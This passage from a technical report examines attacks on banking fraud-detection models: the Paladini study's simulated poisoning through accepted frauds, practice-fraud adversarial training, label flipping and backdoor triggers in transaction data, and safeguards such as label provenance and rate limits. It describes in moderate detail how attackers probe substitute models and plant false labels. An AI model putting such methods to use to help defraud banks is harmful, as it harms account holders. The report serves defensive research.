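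How well the loop works depends on how long the false labels last and how much other data there is. In the example, if the bank had discovered the first ten frauds and labelled them correctly, the average fraud would have fallen to €1,350 and the boundary to €775, so the attacker's own payments would have made the detector stricter. If the bank had started with 100,000 genuine payments instead of 100, the ten mislabelled frauds would have moved the boundary by about three cents.

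### Two simulated months at an Italian bank

The main experiment on this loop is the 2023 study by Paladini and colleagues, which they believe was the first on poisoning in fraud detection. They trained the detectors on an Italian bank's transfers from October 2014 to February 2015. The data covered 58,508 customers and 475,767 transfers, about 4,800 of them fraudulent. Only 627 of the frauds were real, and the rest were synthetic.

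The attacks targeted six detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and an active-learning system. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The active-learning system combined the same random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary payments and flags any payment it reproduces badly as unusual.

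Each simulated attack targeted 30 randomly chosen customers over the last two months of the data. The attacker's program drafted transfers that resembled each victim's usual ones and tested them on a substitute model, reducing the amount when the substitute rejected one. In the black-box and grey-box settings, the substitute was an XGBoost model trained on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013, and it rejected roughly nine in ten drafts. In the white-box setting, the attacker had an exact copy of the detector.

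If the detector flagged any of the transfers, the bank put that customer's account on hold and the attack on that customer ended. Otherwise, the bank recorded the fraudulent transfers as genuine and retrained the detector, and the attacker made more of them. The team tested weekly and fortnightly retraining. It also tested three attack strategies, called conservative, medium and greedy, which differed mainly in how quickly the attacker escalated the fraud. Each result is an average over three simulations.

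When attackers had limited knowledge, the average theft ranged from €41,995 (the random forest against a conservative black-box attacker) to €388,342 (logistic regression against a medium grey-box attacker). The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims. In the cases they caught, the median time to detection ranged from under three days to about 16 days, which gave attackers time to steal before being detected.

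The bank never caught a white-box attacker, who could test every transfer on a copy of the bank's model. When the bank used an SVM, the greedy version of this attacker stole €1,029,231 from its customers. The table gives the amounts stolen, averaged over the three degrees of caution, when the bank retrained its model every two weeks.

| Detector | False positive rate before the attack | Black-box theft | Grey-box theft | White-box theft | Victims protected (black-box) |
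|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 | 85% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 | 63% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 | 59% |
| SVM | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 | 61% |

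As in the group's evasion study, knowing the detector's features gave attackers no consistent advantage. Greedy attackers generally stole more than cautious ones.

Theses from the same university tested other versions of the attack. Ventura's attacker could alter more features of a transfer and had a stronger substitute model, and stole more than €3 million from 15 victims in the attacker's best black-box case. Romeo, in *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems*, reports thefts up to 84 times as large as with the existing method, though the detectors were more likely to flag them. Biarese found that attacks following the substitute model's gradient stole far less, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. The amounts evidently depend heavily on how the researchers design the attacker, so none is an estimate of what a bank would lose.

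### Why two detectors lost less

The random forest and the active-learning system lost about a fifth as much as the SVM to a black-box attacker, but they also flagged more genuine payments. Their false positive rates were 7.3% and 9.4%, while the other four detectors' rates were 5% or less. In the black-box column, the amount stolen rises with every drop in the false positive rate. The random forest's smaller loss therefore does not establish that forests resist poisoning, even though a random forest also did best in the group's evasion study and in most of the FRAUD-RLA tests.

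XGBoost caught almost exactly the same share of ordinary frauds as the random forest (just under 94%) but lost more than three times as much, so recall can't explain the difference.

Ventura's results also suggest that a detector's strictness affects how much it loses. In that thesis, the SVM had by far the highest false positive rate of the eight detectors, at 17.7%, and lost the least to a black-box attacker, which Ventura attributes to its many false alarms. In the study by Paladini and colleagues, the same type of model had the lowest false positive rate and the largest average black-box loss. The two projects used different features and attacks, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm matters most.

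The choice of inputs may have contributed. The random forest and the active-learning system shared a feature set that left out the time of day, which the attacker controlled, while the other four detectors used the time of day. Lunghi and colleagues suggested that relying on inputs outside the attacker's control might make a detector more robust. The difference in inputs would fit that suggestion, though nobody tested it here.

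A bank can't use the stricter detectors unchanged. Paladini and colleagues chose their models with a measure that counted a missed fraud as roughly 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which gave a precision between 12% and 21%. At the false positive rate of around 0.1% that manual checks allow, all six detectors would probably have let more of the attack through.

### Poisoning or repeated evasion?

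Paladini and colleagues report that the amount stolen rose by an average of between 21% and 128% a week in the black-box and grey-box settings, and they attribute the rise to poisoning. Averaging weekly percentage changes can overstate growth. If thefts went from €100 to €300 and back to €100, the changes would be +200% and −67%, an average rise of 67%, even though the weekly amount stolen was the same at the end as at the start.

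The larger problem is that the thefts could have grown without any poisoning. The attacker's program was designed to try larger amounts after each success, and the detector's original boundary may already have allowed them.

Accepted frauds also change the customer's history. On Ana's card from the first section, the five payments in the past month averaged €40, so a payment of €400 was ten times her usual amount. Once the bank has accepted it, her average rises to €100, and another €400 the next day is only four times that. The second fraud therefore appears more normal, even if the model has never been retrained. The detectors in Milan computed their aggregated features from all past payments that the bank believed to be genuine, so this would have happened there too.

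To separate these explanations, the team would have needed a detector that it didn't retrain, but none of the study's four experiments includes one. The growing thefts therefore show that repeated evasion becomes more profitable, but not how much of the growth came from corrupted training data.

The amount of poison gives a reason for doubt. According to the study's own poisoning rates, a black-box or grey-box attacker got between about 55 and 114 frauds into a dataset of 475,767 transfers, or one or two in every 10,000. The dataset also held some 4,800 correctly labelled frauds. The detectors did give recent payments more weight, using

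w = e^(−t/k)

where t is the payment's age in hours and k is 4,380, or half a year. But the oldest payments were only about four months old and still counted half as much as new ones, so the weighting can't have magnified the poison very much.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes an attack that succeeded 91% of the time when 15% of the training data were poisoned, a share several hundred times larger than in the Milan case. A few dozen records could still matter if they are of a kind the model has few other examples of, such as transfers of ordinary size to new recipients from new devices. A tree-based model might add a branch for them, though it is unknown whether this happened in Milan.

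The two retraining schedules provide another hint. If retraining drove the growth, a bank that retrained weekly should lose more than one that retrained every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall, although losses were nearly twice as high with weekly retraining when a white-box attacker faced the neural network. Ventura also found that white-box attackers did better against weekly retraining, but those attackers started a new round after each retraining, so they had twice as many rounds in which to raise the amount. Neither result isolates the effect of the poisoned records.

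Researchers could measure the effect of poisoning with a fairly cheap experiment that replays one fixed sequence of frauds against three copies of a detector, all with up-to-date customer histories. They would freeze the first copy, retrain the second on new data without the frauds it had accepted, and retrain the third on the same new data plus its accepted frauds, labelled as genuine. Any difference between the second and third copies would be due to poisoning.

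The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the harm comes from bad training data, a bank should clean the data or delay using it. If the harm comes from repeated evasion and a shifting history, cleaner training data would not fix most of the problem, and the bank should instead limit how fast a customer's history can change what counts as normal.

### What the attack assumes about victims

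The simulated attacker has read the past transfers of all 30 victims, keeps watching their accounts for two months and can submit transfers in their names. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic for someone using financial malware. Lunghi and colleagues' objection, that malware is much harder to arrange than a stolen card, is stronger here than in the evasion study because access has to last through several retrainings. Most card thieves could not use the loop either, because they lose the card after one refusal or when its owner notices.

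The study also assumes that a victim is protected only if the detector flags a fraud, on the grounds that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But customers read their own statements. The largest limited-knowledge theft, €388,342, averages about €13,000 for each of the 30 victims, including those the bank protected early. In the worst white-box case, the average is more than €34,000. It is hard to believe that many people would lose such sums over two months without calling the bank.

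A complaint would stop the theft from one account and also lead the bank to correct the labels of the frauds it had missed. The next retraining would then include them as examples of the kind of fraud the detector had failed to recognise. In the invented example, the boundary was €775 with the corrected labels and €1,032 without them.

Even without complaints, a bank would probably find much of the poison. An investigator who confirms one fraud normally looks at other recent payments on the same account. The detectors flagged between 53% and 91% of the victims in the limited-knowledge attacks, so investigators would have had reason to examine most of the affected accounts. The paper describes no step in which the bank corrects earlier labels. The investigators also learn nothing from one victim that helps them protect the next, such as a recipient account that appears in several cases.

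These assumptions make the simulated poison last longer than it probably would at a real bank, where its duration would depend on how long labels take to be corrected relative to the time between retrainings. If the bank retrains weekly and customers take a month to notice fraud, a false label could be used in about four retrainings. AWS's advice to leave payments out of the training data until the chargeback window has closed would remove most of that exposure. However, the model would then be trained without the past few weeks of fraud, a serious disadvantage when fraudsters change their methods often. Waiting also doesn't help with thefts so small that the customer never reports them.

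Finally, the attacker's substitute had the same advantage as in the evasion study, because its training data came from the target bank.

### Training on simulated frauds

The defence in the same paper adapts adversarial training, which means training a model on simulated attacks with the correct label. In its original form, by Goodfellow and colleagues, the method adds a second term to the quantity that a neural network minimises:

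J̃ = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ), y)

The first term is the ordinary error on an input x with label y. The second is the error on a version of x altered by the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every feature by the same amount. α sets the balance between them. The network is thus trained on attacks against itself throughout the process.

This form suits fraud detection badly. It needs a gradient, which tree-based models don't provide, and it moves aggregated features to values that no payment may be able to produce. Paladini and colleagues therefore build their practice frauds from real payments. At every retraining, the bank does the following:

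1. It trains the detector as usual, adding any practice frauds left over from earlier rounds.
2. It picks random genuine transfers made since the last retraining, from customers with enough history. It keeps the amount and the time, which a thief can imitate, but changes what a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection.
3. It recalculates the aggregated features and runs the altered transfers through the detector. It discards those that the detector already recognises as fraud and keeps those that pass.
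4. It replaces the original transfers with the altered ones, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again.

In the paper's example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account one evening in October 2014 and confirms the transfer by text message. The practice fraud has the same amount and time, but it goes to a Spanish account, comes through a different internet provider and is not confirmed by text message.

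The bank also simulates follow-up frauds by altering more transfers from customers it has already used in practice frauds. For each changed field, it either draws a new value or reuses the one from the previous practice fraud, with equal probability. This imitates a thief who sometimes switches to another receiving account or connection.

The third step keeps the training focused on altered transfers that the detector currently misses. The bank needs more attempts to find one as the detector improves, so the procedure limits the number of attempts.

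The defence assumes that the bank knows roughly how such an attacker operates, though not which substitute or degree of caution they will choose. It also assumes that the data were clean before the attack began. A bank that adopted the defence after poisoning had begun would start from a corrupted model and might use some of the attacker's own transfers as genuine originals.

### How much the defence helped

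The next table shows how much the defence reduced the average theft, again with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| SVM | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Active learning | 6% | 56% | 24% |

The attacker stole nothing in five of the 36 limited-knowledge tests, four involving XGBoost and one involving the random forest. According to the paper's introduction, the defence still reduced thefts by 31.89% to 95.55% in the worse cases. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because in the detailed results 31.89% is an increase in what a conservative black-box attacker stole from the active-learning system. Among the other systems, the smallest reduction with limited knowledge was 45%, for the neural network.

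Most of the benefit came from catching the first fraud. With the defence, the median time to detection in the limited-knowledge tests was between about two and five days, and once the bank froze a victim's account, fraud on that account could no longer poison the model. The defence was less effective at catching later frauds against the remaining victims. In some tests, those victims' losses grew faster from week to week with the defence than without it.

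Paladini and colleagues take this as a sign that once a fraud has passed, the detector is already poisoned, but a simpler explanation is possible. In the test with the fastest growth, the SVM protected 96% of the victims, leaving between one and two unprotected per simulation. Those few presumably had the accounts that were hardest for the detector to protect, so their losses are a poor guide to the average customer's. The practice frauds may also have been too mild, because they kept the original customer's amount and the detector never trained on a series of growing thefts. Paladini and colleagues suggest making later practice frauds larger.

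A white-box attacker knew about the defence and had a copy of the defended detector, but still drafted transfers by the same method. Thefts fell by between 18% and 84%, because the attacker found fewer victims and could get only smaller amounts past the detector. An attack redesigned around the defence might do better, but this remains to be tested in future work.

The tuning and the test also overlap somewhat. The team used frauds from its own white-box attacks to decide how many practice frauds to add to each detector, then measured the defence against attacks of the same design. A bank wouldn't know this much about its attacker's methods in advance.

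### The price in false alarms

False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flags 5,000 out of 100,000 genuine payments would therefore raise between about 670 and 4,140 extra false alarms. The increase is hard to avoid because the practice frauds resemble some honest behaviour. For example, a customer on holiday who pays a new landlord from a hotel's internet connection makes a transfer much like the one in the paper's example.

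Stricter detectors lost less even without the defence, so part of the benefit might come from strictness alone. The study doesn't compare the defence with lowering the threshold until false alarms rise by the same amount, which would cost a bank almost nothing to set up. But strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even at the top of the reported range, XGBoost's false positive rate would have risen only to about 9.2%, slightly below that of the undefended active-learning system. That system lost about €53,000 to a black-box attacker on average, while the defended XGBoost lost €1,330.

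The team limited the number of practice frauds so that false positives would at most double. XGBoost needed the fewest, at 10%, while the SVM needed as many practice frauds as ordinary ones. For most models, the share of attack transfers missed fell until practice frauds made up about 30%, then began to rise.

Active learning gained the least. With weekly retraining, the theft from that system rose in a few tests, by as much as 39%. The paper doesn't explain why. Used alone, the random forest improved greatly, and the active-learning system contained the same forest, so the weakness probably lies in the autoencoder or in how the system combined the two. An autoencoder that learns without labels can't use the bank's labelling of a practice payment as fraud.

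The section on combining several models returns to adversarial training with *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that assess financial risk.

### Why removing outliers fails

The standard defence against poisoning is to clean the data before training. One common method compares each new record with a small trusted set and discards any that are too far from it. Another trains the model and removes the records that the model fits worst.

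Paladini and colleagues tested two versions of the first method, one based on an autoencoder and one on the distance to neighbouring records. Neither brought a consistent benefit. Compared with no defence, the change in average thefts ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. The researchers attributed this variation mostly to the random choice of victims.

Those swings also indicate how noisy the study is. Differences of 20% or 30% between two averages probably mean little, including the defence's differences of 6% and 24% for active learning. The reductions of more than 80% for XGBoost, the random forest and the SVM are much larger than the noise.

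Outlier removal fails here because the fraudulent payments resemble genuine ones. The attacker chooses amounts and times that fit the victim's habits and submits only payments that a substitute model accepts. The filter is more likely to remove an unusual but honest payment, such as the deposit on a house. In the malware paper, poisoned records built to resemble harmless software similarly got past a filter that removes points far from the centre of their class.

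Monitoring the detector's overall performance wouldn't reveal the attack either. It affected 30 customers out of more than 58,000, so recall on the whole test set might barely change while those customers lost tens of thousands of euros.

Standard adversarial training did no better than outlier removal. The team could apply it only to the neural network, where the average theft rose by 13% in the black-box setting and fell by 4% and 6% in the other two. Training on practice frauds built from real transfers reduced the average theft by 57%, 65% and 35% in the same settings. Training the network to resist small changes in every feature evidently didn't prepare it for a thief who keeps the amount and time ordinary but sends the money somewhere new.

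A bank can also recheck the payments it has accepted before training on them. The malware paper describes a system called KuafuDet that searches for suspicious items among those its detector has passed as harmless, then retrains on them, which raised accuracy by at least 15%. For payments, the recheck would have to use a different model or newer information, such as a complaint about the receiving account, because the detector that accepted the fraud would probably give it a low score again.

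## Poisoning through false labels and hidden triggers

In the Milan experiments, the attacker didn't change any labels, because the bank mislabelled every fraud it missed. But many labels come from customers, merchants and staff, any of whom may be mistaken or dishonest. The simplest attack on labels is label flipping, which changes a record's label and nothing else in the record. A backdoor attack also trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern that the attacker can use later.

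### Who supplies the labels

Banks label most payments by default, eventually treating them as genuine if nobody complains. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements, so the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that a payment was genuine.

*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's online payments, describes the chargeback as one of the most common fraud labels in online shopping. The merchant's label therefore depends on what a customer told the card issuer.

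| Source of the label | How fraud can end up recorded as genuine | How a genuine payment can end up recorded as fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | The victim doesn't notice | Not applicable |
| Customer's dispute | The bank wrongly rejects it | The customer disputes their own purchase |
| Merchant's report | The merchant leaves the fraud out | The merchant reports an honest payment |
| Analyst's verdict | Someone posing as the customer confirms the payment, or the analyst lies | The analyst makes a mistake or lies |
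| Another institution | It fails to pass on a fraud | It passes on a false report |

A model trained on fraud recorded as genuine learns to accept similar payments, and recording genuine payments as fraud makes it raise false alarms. False labels can also do damage before the bank retrains the model, because some aggregated features depend on them. The shop in Ana's example had 5 frauds among 200 recent payments, a fraud rate of 2.5%. Eleven false reports would raise the rate to 8%, above the 7.5% in the small Belgian decision tree's main fraud pattern, so the shop's honest customers would look more suspicious.

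*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes two kinds of false report at Google. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter by reporting spam as "not spam". Other people used false reports to harm competitors, take revenge or cover their tracks. The Gmail attacks show that outsiders do try to poison models through labels, though the article doesn't report how far they succeeded. The same attack would cost more against a bank, because email accounts are much cheaper than bank accounts.

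### Random flipping in insurance data

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, tested label flipping on 1,000,000 insurance claims. They flipped 5% of the labels at random, then compared a random forest trained on the altered data with one trained on the original data.

| Measure | Original labels | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
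| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.72 |

These figures are inconsistent. With a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 2.8%, an accuracy of 74.5% would mean that about 45% of the claims were fraudulent. Precision would then be about 93%, not 38%.

The paper is also unclear about which labels the team flipped. It mentions 5% of the fraud labels in one place and 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels in another. If 10,000 of the million claims were fraudulent, the first version would change 500 labels and the second 50,000. Nearly all of those 50,000 would be on genuine claims, so about 84% of the claims then labelled as fraud would be genuine. The paper's workflow also flips labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the test set contained false labels, even a perfect model would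 have appeared to make mistakes.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points and logistic regression's by about 7. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled some malicious network traffic as harmless. Both tabular foundation models they tested stayed above 99% accuracy with 5% false labels, but one fell to about 88% with 20%.

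But overall accuracy can stay high even when poisoning damages a model's performance on a rare class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound and relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the training data, as cars. The model then mistook about 96% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up a share β of the data, getting every example of it wrong can lower accuracy by at most β. Fraud makes up a tiny share, as the first section's dummy model showed.

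The insurance result is therefore reasonable evidence that false labels can damage a fraud model, but poor evidence of how much damage they do. The paper's abstract also says its defences restore accuracy by 15–20% on average, but the results section reports no test of them.

Random flipping assumes that the attacker can edit the stored training data, which a customer can't do. Zeng and colleagues also note that label attacks require access further up the data pipeline. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) suggests people who might have this access, such as an employee of a data provider who can edit the label field, or someone who has compromised the labelling software. Such a person would have little reason to choose records at random.

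### What customers can do with their own orders

Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a demonstration in which customers could influence the labels on their own orders. The model predicted whether someone would pay for an online order, and unpaid orders were labelled as fraud. A customer could therefore change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate by paying late, or try to get customer support to change it.

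The experiment used a small generated dataset and two simple models. A search algorithm placed the poisoned orders where they would do the most harm.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 100 poisoned orders | Poisoned orders needed to get chosen orders misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 91.5% | 56% | 21 |
| SVM | 95% | 81.5% | 12 |

The SVM's boundary was flexible enough to change locally around a few points, which helped it resist general damage but made a targeted attack easier. The article doesn't give the size of the dataset, so 12 orders may have been a large share of it. The attacker also needed to know a lot about the model and its training data. The demonstration supports the idea that customers can change labels, but not that a dozen orders would affect a real shop's model. A shop could remove much of customers' influence over the labels by recording late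 payment as a separate outcome instead of overwriting the original label.

Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, describes a similar problem from inside AWS's fraud-prevention team. Fraudsters looking for account details that pass the detector leave behind accounts that look suspicious but are never used for anything bad enough to justify a fraud label. Tittelfitz adds that some fraudsters may create and abandon accounts to poison the data.

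AWS found that its models were generally robust to wrong labels in the training data. Wrong labels in the test data caused more trouble because they distort the choice of threshold for flagging fraud. Suppose 10,000 accounts are labelled "genuine", but 100 of them belong to undetected fraudsters. The model flags 99 of the 9,900 honest accounts, a false positive rate of 1%, and also flags 50 of the hidden frauds. The test counts all 149 as false alarms and gives a rate of about 1.5%. A bank with a limit of 1% would raise its threshold and let more fraud through, even though the true rate already met the limit. In Tittelfitz's experiments, the measured false positive rate was up to 190% too high.

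Using the model to correct its own test data makes the measured false positive rate too low rather than too high. If the bank relabels the 100 highest-scoring "genuine" accounts as fraud, only 49 flagged accounts remain among the 9,900 still labelled genuine, and the measured rate falls to about 0.5% because the relabelling has removed many of the model's real false alarms. Tittelfitz proves that, among comparable cleaning methods with the same number of errors, this one underestimates the false positive rate the most. The paper instead recommends training many small models on separate slices of the data and using their votes to identify wrong labels.

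### Backdoors in transaction histories

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If f is a clean model, f′ the backdoored one and T(x) the input x with the trigger added, the attacker wants

f′(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs, and f′(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen answer

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of backdoors in bank data. The models' input was a customer's history as a sequence of merchant category codes, which show what kind of business received each payment. The models predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married, but none predicted fraud.

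In the basic attack, the researchers added one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed the labels. They then added the same codes to test histories and checked whether the model gave the reversed answer. They measured concealment as the share of ordinary histories on which the backdoored and clean models agreed.

Two further versions were meant to hide the backdoor better. One split the model into a trigger detector, a part that answered normally and a part that gave the attacker's answer. The other started from a clean model and changed only its internal representation of two rare codes, so that accuracy on ordinary histories stayed the same.

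| | Leaving the bank | Age group | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | 3,890 | 29,862 | 721,580 |
| Basic backdoor: agreement with clean model | 62% | 75% | 87% |
| Three-part model: agreement with clean model | 81% | 71% | 89% |
| Three-part model: reversed answers with trigger | 99% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Rare codes only: reversed answers with trigger | 41–67% | 48–76% | 82–86% |

The last row covers four types of neural network. The clean models were wrong about 36% to 45% of the time, so a model unaffected by the trigger would give the reversed answer that often. The best-hidden backdoor therefore worked reliably on only one of the three datasets.

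Hiding the attack also required more access, because the three-part and rare-codes versions both involve changing the model or its training procedure. An insider or a model supplier might be able to do that, but someone who can only add records could not. The three-part model would also be obvious to anyone who inspected its structure. Using common merchant codes would make the trigger less conspicuous, but on the dataset tested, the attack then needed four or five codes instead of one or two.

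### Newer backdoors and a card-fraud dataset

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested backdoors on tabular data, including the Kaggle card payments. The attack calculates a single trigger, which is a set of changes across all features, then adds it to a small share of the training records and gives those records the attacker's chosen label. In one test, the researchers altered 2% of the records and trained a model with Google's Vertex AI, a commercial machine-learning platform. On the card data, the trigger worked every time, accuracy on unaltered records was 99.97%, and the platform gave no warning.

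In that test, however, the trigger made payments look fraudulent, which could cause false alarms but wouldn't help a thief. Tajalli and colleagues also tested other models with triggers meant to make payments look genuine, and reported success rates of about 99.9%. But about 99.8% of the payments were genuine to begin with, so unless the test added the trigger only to frauds, a model that ignored it would have scored about the same.

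The Vertex attack should also have been easy to spot by counting the labels. Only 0.17% of the Kaggle payments are frauds, so labelling another 2% as fraud would create more than ten false frauds for every real one. Isolation Forest, a standard method for automatic outlier detection, found none of the poisoned records in two other datasets.

Nassiri and colleagues needed even fewer records to plant a backdoor in tabular foundation models. With 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 examples of network traffic, the trigger made the two models accept about 96% and 99.7% of malicious traffic. The trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above their average, so a basic range check might have caught it. These models take their labelled examples at prediction time, so a bank using one would have no retraining step at which to catch a bad record. It would have to protect the example set as carefully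 as training data.

### Safeguards for labels and new versions

No single check covers both false labels and hidden triggers.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for labels to mature | Fraud that victims report late | False disputes, dishonest staff, fraud nobody reports |
| Recording who supplied and changed each label | Suspicious patterns from one merchant, analyst or tool | Many sources that each do a little |
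| Capping one source's weight | A flood of reports from one source | An attacker with many accounts |
| Trusted test set | A clear loss of recall on known fraud | Triggers and new kinds of fraud missing from the set |
| Comparing old and new models | Sudden changes in scores | Slow changes, and triggers absent from the traffic |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Nothing by itself, but limits further damage | False labels still in the stored data |

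Recording the source of each label makes the other safeguards more useful. If a bank discovers that a merchant has been filing false reports, it can remove all of that merchant's labels and retrain the model. The record should keep the old label and the time of each change, because an insider might alter labels long after the payment. The cryptographic signatures that Raff and colleagues recommend would help reveal such edits.

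Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report. How well such a cap works depends on how hard it is to open another account. If each merchant can supply at most 100 fraud labels, someone with 50 shell merchants can still supply 5,000.

The trusted test set should contain carefully checked frauds and genuine payments, stored where the people and systems that label training data can't edit them. Bursztein's version blocks the release of a model that misclassifies them. The bank needs to measure recall on fraud separately, for the reason *Poisoned Acoustics* gives. It also needs to keep adding recent frauds to the set, or a model could pass the test while missing newer kinds of fraud.

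Before release, the bank can run the new model alongside the old one on live payments without acting on the new model's predictions. Large differences are worth investigating, but they may only mean that the new model has learned to detect a new type of fraud. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual attack, so it makes sense to compare it with an older version too. Ermilova and colleagues' best-hidden backdoor would probably pass either comparison, because it behaved like the clean model whenever its rare trigger codes were absent.

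Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that many poisoned models perform normally in validation. They offer a statistical test for whether a data source has changed in a way that could poison a model, which they tried on images. The test assumes that the source was once clean, so a bank would need an archive it trusts before it could try something similar.

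Rollback requires dated copies of the model, its training data and its threshold. Restoring the old model stops the new one from doing more harm, but the bank has to find and remove the false labels before it retrains, or the problem will return. Meanwhile, the bank is using a model that wasn't trained on recent fraud. Retraining on newer data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. When Tajalli and colleagues changed part of the data and retrained, the trigger's success fell to between 19% and 24% for one type of neural network but stayed above 91% for another.

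### The price of waiting

Solozobov writes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more when evaluating fraud models. Testing before release adds to the delay, and Solozobov says confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer in total. A fraud method that appears in January might then not influence the model until summer.

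The research supports the general concern but doesn't quantify it for a bank. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites work by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as labels arrived later. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a delay of 1,000 records considerably reduced the performance of two models that learn continuously.

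Some labels can be used sooner than others. An analyst's confirmation of fraud is useful at once, while a "genuine" label based only on the absence of complaints becomes more reliable with time. But a model trained on recent frauds without any recent genuine payments might learn to treat anything new, such as a shop that has just opened, as suspicious. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes a method that learns from both investigators' recent feedback and older, more complete labels. This reduces the delay, but makes the analysts' accounts and tools more valuable to an attacker.

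### One client's influence on a shared model

A vendor that trains one model on many clients' payments receives labels from people it doesn't employ. A false report from one shop could then harm an honest customer at other shops too. Bursztein advises checking reports and combining them with other evidence before penalising anyone.

Most clients probably have little overall influence on models this large. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a model trained on billion-scale data from one of the world's largest payment networks. A shop with 10,000 payments would supply 0.001% of a billion records. But the shop could have much more influence on how the model handles a rare kind of payment if few other clients supplied examples.

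Most research on dishonest participants concerns federated learning, in which each institution trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. Zeng and colleagues explain that the server cannot inspect the underlying records. According to *AntiFLipper* (2025), updates trained on flipped labels can be of ordinary size, so limiting update size may not stop them. The paper's defence compares each participant's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels, but it works less well when attackers falsify their reports and the participants' label mixes differ greatly. The study considers settings with up to 40% malicious participants, which is a different problem from one dishonest shop among thousands. A vendor that collects payment records centrally can at least inspect them and remove a client's labels.

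None of these studies measures how much one client can change a commercial fraud model that others rely on. A vendor could measure this by retraining the model without that client's data and counting how many of the other clients' payments moved across those clients' thresholds. Doing this for every client would be expensive, but the vendor could start with those that supply an unusually large share of the labels for any one country, type of merchant or kind of fraud.

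## Limiting queries and what each answer reveals

An attacker needs many answers from the detector to find a fraudulent payment it will not flag, or to copy the model through its API. A defender can allow each attacker fewer queries or make each answer less informative.

### Where a limit can apply

A rate limit caps how many requests or payments one source can make in a given time. Its effect depends on what the defender counts as one source.

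| Limit applied to | What it can slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Queries made with stolen credentials | Must leave room for all the owner's normal traffic |
| Merchant | A burst of test payments at one shop | Attackers can spread out over many shops |
| Card | Repeated attempts on one stolen card | Useless against someone who uses each card once |
| Customer account | Many cards or amounts tried from one account | Attackers can open or hijack more accounts |
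| Device | Many accounts used from one phone or computer | Attackers can switch or disguise devices |
| Network address | Simple scripts running on one connection | Attackers can rent addresses; families and offices share them |
| Recipient | Money from many victims flowing to one account | Attackers can use more receiving accounts |

Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* warns that filtering on a single signal, such as the network address, is usually not enough. It suggests combining several limits, such as how many cards can be added to one account and how many customers can be created from one address in a day. The limits need to cover saving a card as well as paying with it. Card testers prefer saving cards because the check doesn't normally appear on the cardholder's statement.

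A payment-frequency rule, often called a velocity rule, can require an extra check instead of blocking anyone outright. In one of Stripe's examples, the first payment attempt from an address goes through freely, but further attempts over the next several hours require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

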